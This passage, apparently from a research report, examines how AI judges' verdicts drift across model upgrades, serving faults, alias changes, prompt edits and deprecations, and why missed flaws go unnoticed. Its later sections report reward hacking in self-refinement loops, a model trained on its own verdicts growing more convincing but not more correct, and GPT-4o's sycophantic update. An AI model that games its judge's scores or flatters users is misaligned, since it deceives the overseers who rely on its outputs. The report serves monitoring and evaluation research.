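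Some judges that no longer give useful scores might therefore still be useful for comparing two proposals directly. But a comparison doesn't show whether to flag a proposal, because the better of the two can still be bad. To decide that, the team would have to compare each proposal with one whose quality it already knows.

### How much of the change is noise?

Many automated research systems pick the most promising ideas for further work, so Zhang and Yang looked at the top 30% of the pool. Turnover is the share of these proposals that drop out of the top 30% when the new version scores the pool. Some would drop out even if the old version scored the pool again, so they also had every judge score it a second time. The noise floor is the disagreement between an unchanged judge's two sets of scores.

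The table also gives Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is essentially the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover in the top 30%, old to new | 37% | 39% | 59% |
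| Turnover when the old version repeats | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Turnover when the new version repeats | 29% | 11% | 3% |
| τ between old and new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| τ when the old version repeats | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| τ when the new version repeats | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Much of Qwen's turnover is noise. If a team replaced Qwen 3.5 with Qwen 3.6 and 37% of the model's favourite proposals dropped out, about a quarter of the favourites would have dropped out even without the new version. Gemma's order changed far more between versions than between runs of either version. This is stronger evidence of a changed order than the reversal between weak and strong proposals, because a judge could also lower the weak ones and raise the strong ones by spreading its scores further apart, which leaves the order the same.

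Mistral-Small's turnover of 59% between versions is not far from the 70% expected from two random selections of 30%. But the older version was already erratic, with a turnover of 38% against itself. Although the newer version is broken, it would look like the best of the six judges on repeatability alone. Its turnover against itself is only 3% because nearly all its scores are tied and a fixed tie-breaking rule keeps selecting the same proposals.

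Zhang and Yang report that turnover exceeds the average noise floor by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral-Small. Subtracting the floors in the table from the turnover gives about 11, 22 and 39, in the same order. The published values seem to come from a different set of turnover figures in an appendix, which range from 34% to 52%. Turnover exceeds the floor for all three families either way, but the size of the excess is uncertain for Gemma and Mistral-Small.

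### Does the new version simply know more?

Perhaps the new version judges a proposal differently because it has better information, for example because its training data included the finished paper. In that case, giving both versions the same information should bring their scores together. Zhang and Yang tested this by adding text to the prompt:

- a packet of plain facts about the proposal, such as its method and datasets
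- a "defect certificate" listing specific problems with the proposal, without saying how serious they are

A language model from a fourth family wrote both kinds of text, and both versions of a judge received identical copies.

Any extra text might affect the scores, so each kind of added text had a placebo. For one proposal about reinforcement learning, the real facts named the algorithm and the four datasets the researchers planned to use, while the placebo facts explained what reinforcement learning is. The placebo for a certificate was a certificate written for a different proposal, matched for length and style.

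The facts did little. The table shows the gap between versions, in standard deviations, on 80 proposals for Qwen and 48 for Gemma.

| Added to the prompt | Qwen (new version more lenient) | Gemma (new version stricter) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Facts about the proposal | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Placebo facts | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The placebo facts closed more of the gap than the real ones in both families, although the difference could be chance. The small narrowing under the real facts probably comes from having a block of facts in the prompt, regardless of their content. Without a placebo, Zhang and Yang might have credited it to better information.

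This doesn't rule out every explanation based on knowledge. The packets were designed to include little information relevant to a proposal's quality, and by a rough count of shared words they touched on only 5% of its known risks. The certificates are a better test because they covered 29%, but their results are inconclusive. On flawed proposals, certificates narrowed the gap by 0.18 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.38. An unplanned comparison with the placebo certificates found a significant effect. Zhang and Yang then repeated that comparison as a planned test on the Mistral models and found no significant effect (−0.08, with an interval from −0.49 to 0.33). That interval is wide enough to allow a moderate effect, and certificates written by experts might work better.

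The two Qwen versions also responded differently to placebo certificates, which list defects from another proposal. When a clean proposal came with one, Qwen 3.5 lowered the proposal's score by 0.95 points, but Qwen 3.6 lowered it by only 0.30. Both Gemma versions lowered it by 0.27. If a workflow passes one model's criticism to another for a final verdict, an upgrade may change how much irrelevant criticism affects the result.

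Some evidence suggests that prior knowledge matters. Qwen 3.6 could identify the original paper for 29% of proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. The gap between versions was 0.155 standard deviations larger on proposals that the newer version recognised. This extra gap shrank to 0.04 with the real facts but stayed at 0.16 with the placebo. However, the recognised proposals were older and reviewers had rated them higher, and the change was not statistically reliable when Zhang and Yang compared proposals individually.

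Two versions can make different assessments from the same information. Zhang and Yang had a DeepSeek model compare the reasons that the old and new versions gave for the same proposals. Among proposals whose score moved by at least one point, the reasons had the same substance in only 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral-Small. In the rest, the assessments differed. The formula assumes that both versions make the same assessments z(x), so it is at best a simplification.

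Qwen 3.6 also cited an average of 0.77 more defects per proposal than Qwen 3.5, yet judged the proposals more favourably overall. A team could therefore have thought the new version stricter if it counted objections, or more lenient if it looked at scores. These counts are provisional because no person checked the DeepSeek model's comparisons.

### What recalibration can and cannot restore

Recalibration means finding a function h that turns each old score into the score the new version would give. Such a function exists if the new version weighs the criteria in the same proportions as the old one, that is, if w_new = c × w_old for some positive number c. Starting from an old score s:

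1. Reverse g_old to recover the total, w_old · z + b_old.
2. Subtract b_old, which leaves w_old · z.
3. Multiply by c, which gives w_new · z.
4. Add b_new and apply g_new.

In one line:

h(s) = g_new(c × [g_old⁻¹(s) − b_old] + b_new)

This repair works when a new version shifts every score by the same amount, or stretches or compresses the scale, because the new score can be calculated from the old one alone.

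If the proportions change, the old score no longer contains enough information to calculate the new one. If we add a sixth proposal, F, to the invented example, with a soundness of 8 and a novelty of 8, the old version gives both A and F a score of 8. The version that counts only soundness gives F a score of 8 and A a score of 6. No function h can convert the old scores to the new ones, because h(8) would have to be both 8 and 6. The old version lost the difference between A and F when it added soundness and novelty together.

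Without such a tie, a lookup table could reproduce the new scores for the original five proposals, turning 8 into 6, 7 into 8, and so on. But it would only record answers the team already had, and it would fail when F arrived. Calibration methods normally use monotone functions, which fail even without ties because they either keep the order of all scores or reverse it completely.

To see why, take two proposals x and y and let u = z(x) − z(y) be the difference between their assessments. The old version prefers x if w_old · u is positive, and the new version prefers x if w_new · u is positive. Unless one set of weights is a multiple of the other, there are differences u for which w_old · u is positive and w_new · u is negative. A and B are an example. A scores 2 points lower on soundness and 4 higher on novelty, so

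w_old · u = 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 4 = 1

w_new · u = 1 × (−2) + 0 × 4 = −2

An increasing function keeps A above B, but the new version prefers B to A. A decreasing function puts B above A, but it also puts C above B, and both versions prefer B to C. So every monotone function gets at least one pair wrong. The general proof assumes only that the proposals vary enough for such pairs to occur, as they would in most large collections.

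Recalibration did even worse in practice than the theory suggests. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line from old scores to new ones on 24 anchors and tested it on other proposals. They had decided in advance that recalibration should remove at least two thirds of the average gap. For Qwen, it turned a gap of 0.18 standard deviations into one of 0.20 in the opposite direction. For Gemma, it turned a negligible gap of 0.06 into one of 0.74.

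Poorly chosen anchors caused part of this failure. Gemma 3 had given all its anchors scores between 6 and 8, so they contained almost no information about how lower scores should change. Zhang and Yang therefore fitted the line again on random samples from the pool. With 40 Qwen proposals, the new line typically removed 76% of the average gap, and with 80 it removed 81%. For Gemma, it typically removed only 25%, even with 80 proposals.

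Correcting the average does little to correct the scores of individual proposals. For Qwen, the best mapping reduced the typical error in predicting a new score from 0.83 points to 0.81. For Gemma, all five mappings predicted the new scores less accurately than the unadjusted old scores did. In Sunkavalli's study of essays, calibration also removed the judges' average offset but left most of the error on individual essays.

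Zhang and Yang attribute what remains to a lasting difference in how the versions respond to particular proposals. This explanation is convincing for Gemma but much less so for Qwen. When they scored the pool twice, the differences between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 on individual proposals correlated at 0.81 between the two passes. For Qwen the correlation was only 0.25, so about three quarters of the variation in its differences was chance. No function could remove that chance variation, but averaging several calls would reduce it.

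Gemma's differences also followed a pattern. Compared with Gemma 3, the newer version favoured proposals that were longer, that reviewers had rated as more rigorous, or that it recognised. These and other features explained 46% of the variation in these differences. Length doesn't seem to be the cause. Zhang and Yang shortened the 24 proposals with the most unusual differences by about a third and, separately, removed hedging and emphasis from them. Neither edit changed the differences noticeably. The new version was apparently responding to something in the content, but the study can't show which criteria had gained or lost weight.

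### Three upgrades and one main kind of text

Three upgrades are enough to disprove a general rule about newer judges, but they can't show how common each kind of change is. The models are also fairly small, with 24 to 31 billion parameters. Zhang and Yang also tried their proposed audit on pairs of GPT and DeepSeek models, but couldn't keep the weights of those hosted services fixed.

The judges also never assessed their own proposals. If a team upgrades a model that writes proposals and assesses them, both the proposals and the judging will change, and either change could shift the average score.

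A smaller test on computer code gave different results. The same six models reviewed 48 short Python programs, half correct and half with a deliberately inserted bug. Qwen's clear shift on proposals almost disappeared (0.08 standard deviations more lenient, with an interval that includes zero). Gemma's average shift was again uncertain, but its separation of correct from faulty programs rose from 1.61 to 4.64, much as its separation had risen on proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2, which had given 93% of proposals the same score, gave its most common score to only 31% of the programs. It was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than its predecessor but separated correct from faulty programs almost as well (1.50 against 1.66). A team that tested this upgrade only on code would have found a lenient but working judge and missed that it could barely distinguish one research proposal from another.

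## How can the judge change while the model name stays the same?

Between 4 March and 20 April 2026, the setup behind the name "Opus 4.6" in Claude Code changed six times, while users saw the same name throughout. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces a wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Providers can also assign a name to different weights or withdraw a version, and teams can change the judge themselves by editing their prompt.

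### Seven weeks of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code

The table shows what a user of Opus 4.6 got if they kept the default settings.

| Dates in 2026 | Default reasoning effort | Context fault after an idle hour | Length limit in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | high | no | no |
| 4 to 25 March | medium | no | no |
| 26 March to 6 April | medium | yes | no |
| 7 to 9 April | high | yes | no |
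| 10 to 15 April | high | no | no |
| 16 to 19 April | high | no | yes |
| From 20 April | high | no | no |

Sonnet 4.6 went through the same changes, and the length limit also applied to Opus 4.7. Two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, had the same problems.

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to freeze. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium.

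Nobody has published how the effort setting affects Opus 4.6's critiques, and even the direction of the effect is hard to guess, because more reasoning didn't reliably help models object to false premises or nonsense. Kaplan found in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) that reasoning before an answer can hide drift, so the setting also affects what a test can detect. Claude Code now runs Opus 4.7 at "xhigh" effort by default and other models at "high", so a team that compares Opus 4.6 with 4.7 at their defaults is also comparing two effort levels.

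The context fault came from an attempt to save money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the old reasoning once. Instead, it cleared all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. The model lost most of its record of why it had made earlier choices, and users noticed that it was forgetful and repetitive.

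Suppose a team had Opus 4.6 propose the hedge count, left the session idle over lunch, and then asked there whether the metric was sound. The proposal would still be in the context, but the reasoning behind it would soon disappear. Losing that reasoning would not necessarily make the model a better critic. The conversation would still show the proposal as the model's own work, which was enough to make models lenient in the experiments on self-attribution bias. A critique in a fresh session would have avoided the fault, as long as nobody left that session idle too.

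The length limit was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but it also applied to the older models. It could severely restrict a critic, since a 100-word answer would leave fewer than four words for each of the 27 weaknesses in a typical Opus 5.5 critique from Guo's study. It is unknown how often the exception for detailed tasks would have applied.

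### How Anthropic found the causes

Users began to complain in early March. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline.

The context fault had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of software test. Two unrelated experiments then masked it, and staff took more than a week to find the cause. The length limit had also passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found its effect only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

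At least one user measured the decline independently. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model had begun to edit code before researching the problem and was reasoning less. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found.

Anthropic also had two versions of Claude review the faulty code change, with access to the other code they needed for context. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. This is a rare comparison of two versions on the same real flaw, but a single bug can't show that the newer version is the better critic. Anthropic doesn't report how many times each version reviewed the change, or how often either one objects to sound code, so the difference could be due to chance or to Opus 4.7 flagging code more readily.

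None of the three changes affected the API, the interface through which a team's own software sends requests to a model. A team that called Opus 4.6 this way, with its own system prompt and effort setting, would have had the same judge throughout. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that apparent declines in a model often come from the surrounding tools or infrastructure. Changes to the infrastructure can still affect a team that uses the API without those tools.

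### Serving faults that reached the API

In August and September 2025, faults in the systems that run Claude affected users, including those using the API. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error, a misconfiguration that corrupted text, and a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the processor.

The routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted.

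The routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too. This matters for teams that ask several times and combine the verdicts, because the benefit depends on the sessions being independent. Anthropic mentions only follow-up requests, so new sessions may not have been affected, but a team can't check which server answered.

The misconfiguration sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, which a reader would notice. The compiler bug was harder to see because it could drop the most probable token. If a judge is about to write "flawed" and the software drops that word, the judge can write "sound" instead, and nothing in the text looks wrong. Anthropic confirmed the bug for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Whether it appeared depended on details such as the batch size,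 so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic had already found in December 2024 that its software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero.

Anthropic says its checks missed the faults because its evaluations were noisy, its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A judge that writes the wrong one-word verdict may not have the chance to recover that a model has when it writes a program over many steps.

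### When the name moves to different weights

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to replace the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, edited the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began to restore the earlier version on Monday. In less than a week, the name "GPT-4o" referred to the old version, the new one, the new one with an edited system prompt, and the old one again.

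OpenAI had trained the new version of GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Several tests before the launch failed to stop the update:

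- Evaluations on fixed sets of questions, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy.

None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and didn't announce it because the company expected the effect to be subtle.

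OpenAI hasn't reported whether the new version approved more flawed research plans. It may have, but assistant training hardly changed Qwen3.5's hit rate on SoundnessBench.

An alias can also move in the other direction. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI points at whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT is using. In each of 14 conversations, another model played a trusting user who discussed conspiracy theories, strange experiences or half-formed theories for 20 turns. GPT-5 graded every reply for harmful behaviours, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and for helpful ones, such as pushing back.

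In August 2025, the harmful behaviours outweighed the helpful ones by about ten to one, but in October the helpful behaviours were ahead by a similar factor. The August results came from an earlier benchmark by one of the co-authors, so the procedure might have differed slightly. But GPT-4o scored about the same in both rounds, so a difference in procedure probably doesn't explain such a large reversal. Human graders also scored the October conversations and found the helpful behaviours ahead by only 2.6 to one, so the exact size of the reversal is less certain.

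These conversations differ greatly from research criticism, although pushing back against a user's false belief is somewhat like flagging a bad construct. Kirgis and colleagues also found that human graders gave GPT-4o a score of 12.7 for harmful behaviour when it was used through the API and 7.4 in ChatGPT. If a team tests its judge through the API and then uses the chat application, the test results may therefore not apply.

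### What the GPT-4 dispute was about

The argument over how to interpret such changes goes back to 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The first version of the paper tested both models on whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and the June model did far worse. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was losing its abilities.

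In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected that all 500 numbers were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. In signal detection terms, the threshold had moved from one extreme to the other, and neither version could tell primes from composites. A team that tested a judge only on bad designs could likewise mistake a shift in threshold for a change in ability.

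Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat for an update. Later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and affects which capabilities the model uses for a given prompt. On this view, the paper showed only that behaviour had changed.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised their test to include 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called almost 99% of the numbers composite, so it was right about half the time. But the March version's 84% is far above chance, which seems to contradict the claim that it couldn't tell primes from composites either.

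The choice of composite numbers probably explains the difference. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of the composites in that range are even, and about 95% have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with such small factors. A model that checked for obvious factors and otherwise answered "prime" would do well on the revised test but no better than chance on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

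By June, GPT-4 had largely stopped writing out its checks, even when the prompt told it to think step by step. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The capability may well have survived, but the old prompt no longer brought it out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is little comfort to someone whose workflow has stopped working. A team has the same problem if its judge could still find a flaw, but only with a rewritten prompt.

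In the revision, Chen, Zaharia and Zou also answered an objection about programming. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered had fallen from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Once they removed the extra text, they found that the share that passed the tests had risen between versions, from 52% to 70%.

Some of the other changes would directly affect a model used as a judge. GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of survey questions in March but on only 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 kept answering nearly all of them, but 27% of its opinions changed. Two runs of the same version of GPT-3.5 differed on only 2.8% of opinions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance explains only a small part of the change.

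### When the team edits the judging prompt

Teams often reword a judging prompt after the judge misses something, and this can change the scores more than a new model would. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (ICLR 2026 workshop), Zhu had ChatGPT score the same eight saved Gemini outputs with three versions of a judging prompt. The average score was 0 out of 10 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third.

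The change probably came from how the judge applied one rule, that each output should have three sections. With the original prompt, the judge marked all eight outputs as breaking this rule, and with the later prompts it marked none. This was a single group of eight outputs, so it shows how far scores can move, not how far they usually do.

*MOSS* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring search and recommendation services, reports a smaller effect. Changing the prompt or response format moved the AUROC of OpenAI's o3 by about 0.04. The same guidance made GPT-5 and Gemini materially worse, so a team can't assume an edit it tested on one judge will be safe with another. Zhu advises against combining scores from different versions of a judging prompt.

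### When the provider withdraws a version

Pinning a snapshot protects a team from a repointed alias only while the provider keeps the snapshot running. Anthropic planned to withdraw Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from its API on 15 June 2026. Make, an automation service, warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using the two models would then fail.

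An error message is hard to miss, but the replacement model may judge differently without anyone noticing. Make listed Sonnet 4.6 as the replacement for Sonnet 4, although Sonnet 4.6 was much stricter on Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays. The model's name changes in this case, but perhaps only in a configuration file. If the team's software labels the judge "reviewer", the researchers who read its verdicts may never learn that an engineer has replaced the model.

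Providers' promises about withdrawal mostly concern notice:

- OpenAI promises to notify affected customers by email and in its documentation. In OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a notice of 20 July 2026 gives developers six months to stop using a group of older audio models.
- Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Anthropic adds that Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement dates, so the same version can disappear from one platform before another.

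Chat applications can remove models with less notice. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, but said the API would not change for the time being.

A pinned snapshot may become less dependable even before it is retired. Anthropic warns that deprecated models, which still work but have a retirement date, are likely to be less reliable than active ones, though this may refer to outages rather than worse answers. Keeping the weights fixed also wouldn't have prevented the serving faults of 2025, which arose outside the weights.

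Long projects are especially likely to be affected when a provider changes the model behind a name. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models try to persuade people on harmful topics, tested three releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March, May and June 2025, after Google changed the Gemini endpoints twice during the test's design. On two of the most extreme topics, the June release attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier ones.

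OpenAI plans to shut down the snapshot "gpt-5-2025-08-07" on 11 December 2026, along with the matching snapshot of GPT-5 mini. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks whether the alias "gpt-5-mini" will keep working after that, and which model it will then refer to. If the alias does keep working, a team could switch to it to keep its workflow running, but it would get a judge it hadn't chosen. It is safer for the team to choose the new version itself and run both judges on the same items while the old one is still available. After the shutdown, the team can compare the new judge only with the old judge's saved verdicts.

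## Why does the workflow break without anyone noticing?

When a judge stops detecting a flaw, the team gets the same result as if the flaw didn't exist. Suppose one version flags that a proposal's hedge count never compares a chatbot's statements with its beliefs, and the next version doesn't. The proposal then passes with the same record as a sound one, so nobody has a reason to reopen it.

The team usually hears about false alarms within days, because someone has to deal with them. A researcher who receives an objection to a sound design must answer it, and will probably complain. The team learns about misses much later, if at all.

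This asymmetry depends on people reading the flags. If software automatically discards every flagged proposal, nobody disputes the false alarms, and good ideas are lost unnoticed too. When researchers do read the flags, some of the objections they dismiss as false alarms are probably right, since the experts in SoundnessBench found many of the highly rated proposals unsound.

### The same 66 flags

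Suppose a judge assesses 200 constructs, 40 of them bad. Its hit rate is 65% and its false-alarm rate is 25%, close to GPT-5.4's rates on SoundnessBench. An update then lowers the hit rate to 45% and raises the false-alarm rate to 30%.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 66 | 66 |
| Passes | 134 | 134 |
| Bad constructs flagged | 26 | 18 |
| Sound constructs flagged | 40 | 48 |
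| Bad constructs missed | 14 | 22 |
| Share of flags that are right | 39% | 27% |
| Share of passes that are bad | 10% | 16% |

A dashboard of flag counts would show only the first two rows, which don't change. But d′ has fallen from 1.06 to 0.40, so the judge has lost most of its ability to tell bad constructs from sound ones.

If π is the share of constructs that are bad, the share that the judge flags is

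πH + (1 − π)F

The overall share of constructs flagged stays the same if the false-alarm rate F rises by π/(1 − π) times the fall in the hit rate H, where π is the share of constructs that are bad. If 20% are bad, that factor is a quarter, so a rise of 5 percentage points in false alarms hides a fall of 20 points in hits. If only 5% were bad, a rise of about 1 point would hide the same fall.

The two changes can go unnoticed even if they don't cancel exactly. If the hit rate fell to 45% and the false-alarm rate stayed at 25%, the judge would raise 58 flags instead of 66. The count for a batch of 200 has a standard deviation of 6 or 7, and the difference between two batches has a standard deviation of about 9, so a drop of 8 would look like ordinary week-to-week variation.

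A more careful team might check whether each flag was right. It would find that the share of correct flags fell from 39% to 27%, but with 66 flags in each batch, that is only about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be chance. Even a team that believed the fall was real might conclude that the judge was flagging too much and respond to the complaints by telling it to flag less. If the new instruction brought false alarms back to 25% and left d′ at 0.40, the hit rate would fall further, to 39%, and misses, which the team couldn't see, would rise from 22 to about 24.

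### Signs that look healthy

Reading a sample of the judge's reasons may not reveal a problem with its scores. Mistral-Small 3.2 wrote a specific assessment of each proposal while giving nearly all of them the same score. Even judges that work normally can give reasons that don't match their verdicts. Guo removed the scores from Opus 4.6's reviews of 22 papers and asked the same model to rate the papers from its own critiques. Its ratings favoured acceptance for 36% of them, compared with 82% in the original reviews. When Guo also supplied the papers, the share was 64%, so part of the gap arose because the critiques left out many of the papers' strengths. In another case, four models identified the same discrepancy in an award-winning paper but rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2 out of 4.

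Summary statistics can look stable even when a model's scores on individual criteria explain little of its overall verdicts. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), Feuer, Tseng and colleagues had four older models compare answers on five criteria, such as correctness and style, and then give an overall verdict. Depending on the model and its reasoning setting, the criterion scores failed to explain between 26% and about 90% of the variation in the verdicts. Yet the rankings looked almost perfectly stable once the benchmark converted the verdicts into chess-style Elo ratings.

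The software that processes a judge's replies can make a breakdown look like a normal result. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system in which one model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a second model, the judge, which rated code from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, and the software recorded a 3 for every item. Since 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken instructions as an improvement. This is a single engineer's field report, but the same fault could easily occur in a workflow built on flags if the software records an unreadable reply as "no flag".

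Teams may also miss a change because they assume that a version with better benchmark results is a better critic. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges can agree well with people across a wide range of systems and still agree poorly when the systems are similar in ability. The paper covers rankings of AI systems, not research proposals. But a bad construct may differ from a sound one only in a missing comparison, so telling them apart is more like comparing two similar systems than comparing a strong one with a weak one.

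The experiment rarely exposes the mistake, because the hedge count will run without errors and produce a number for every chatbot. The log won't show it either, since it has no record of an objection the judge never made. The team may learn that the number is meaningless only when someone catches a high-scoring chatbot in a lie, perhaps months later. By then the provider may have updated the judge again, and the team will have several other possible causes to check, including the data, the code and the hypothesis.

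### Revising until the judge stops objecting

Many workflows send a flagged proposal back for revision and then run the judge again. *APRES* (2026) describes such a system for papers, in which one model scores a paper, another rewrites it, and the search continues from the highest-scoring version. If a team repeats the cycle until the judge flags nothing, every proposal that leaves the loop will have passed the judge.

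Chance alone can get a bad proposal through. Suppose the revisions are cosmetic and the judge from the example flags a bad proposal with a probability of 65% in each round, independently of earlier rounds. The probability of at least one pass in five rounds is

1 − 0.65⁵ = 88%

so about 35 of the 40 bad constructs would get through. The real figure should be lower, because a judge that recognises a flaw will often object to it every time. But rewording a proposal can also change the judge's usual verdict.

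The update in the example would look like progress on a dashboard, because the team would reach approval faster. On the same assumptions, a bad proposal needs 1/(1 − H) rounds on average to pass, and a sound one needs 1/(1 − F). The average over all 200 proposals falls from 1.64 rounds to 1.51 because the bad ones now pass much sooner.

A model that revises work in response to a judge can also raise the judge's scores without improving the work. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge of 23 college application essays over five rounds. The judge's scores rose well above those of human graders, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. When a copy of the judge was given only the current essay, its scores stayed close to the human scores. The gap was clear when author and judge were given the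 same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they were given different numbers. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and both models are now old.

The effect is much stronger when training changes the model's weights. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Zhou trained a small Qwen3 model on school mathematics, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three judges did, also passed more of the wrong answers after training (55%, up from 44%). When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy didn't widen.

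Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by stopping the model from writing out its reasoning. This matters because of a simple limit. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, M the judge's miss rate and F its false-alarm rate. The pass rate is a(1 − F) + (1 − a)M, so it exceeds the true accuracy by

(1 − a)M − aF

which can't be more than 1 − a. At an accuracy of about 20%, the limit is about 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model could reason and was right 84% of the time, the gap was only 9 points. A team whose proposals are mostly sound therefore has less to lose from a loop like this than one that generates hundreds of ideas in the hope that a few are good.

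Zhou also found that a judge passed only 1% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first, compared with 72% when it was instructed to recompute the answer. Research designs have no single correct answer to compare with, but before showing the judge a proposed metric, a team could ask it what evidence the claim would need. Zhou's experiments don't show whether this would work.

Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested the rule of stopping once the judge reports no errors. A Gemini model converted pictures of tables into web code, and a judge listed errors for it to correct in up to seven revisions. Kim measured how closely each version matched the true table, on a scale from 0 to 1. The stopping rule lowered the average score by 0.016 on 476 financial tables compared with keeping the first draft, and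 made no clear difference on 272 tables from other documents.

Some tables were damaged much more than those averages show. After seven revisions, 12% of the financial tables and 4% of the others had lost more than 0.10, and the judge did not detect these losses. Bad advice wasn't the main cause, since the average decline was just as large when Kim removed the judge's comments and only asked for an improved version. However, the average decline did not recur in later runs, and the loop helped a weaker model that started with poorer drafts. Copying a table also leaves much less room for improvement than designing an experiment does.

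### When revision helps

Revising work in response to one judge's feedback sometimes produces improvements that other judges recognise. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, took 30 papers submitted to ICLR, 25 of them rejected, and had an AI system revise the text, code and experiments over five rounds. A model reviewer with no memory of earlier drafts guided most of the revisions. Its scores rose steadily, as did those of a separate AI reviewer whose comments the system never saw. Without reviewers' comments, the same system improved the papers much less.

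The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea. This is partly because it had instructions to leave the central contribution alone and to record any objection that would require changing it as unresolved. The rule is sensible for a team to copy, since it keeps a fundamental objection on record when the system can't answer it. But the independent reviewer was also a model, and Zhou's results show that different models can share a blind spot.

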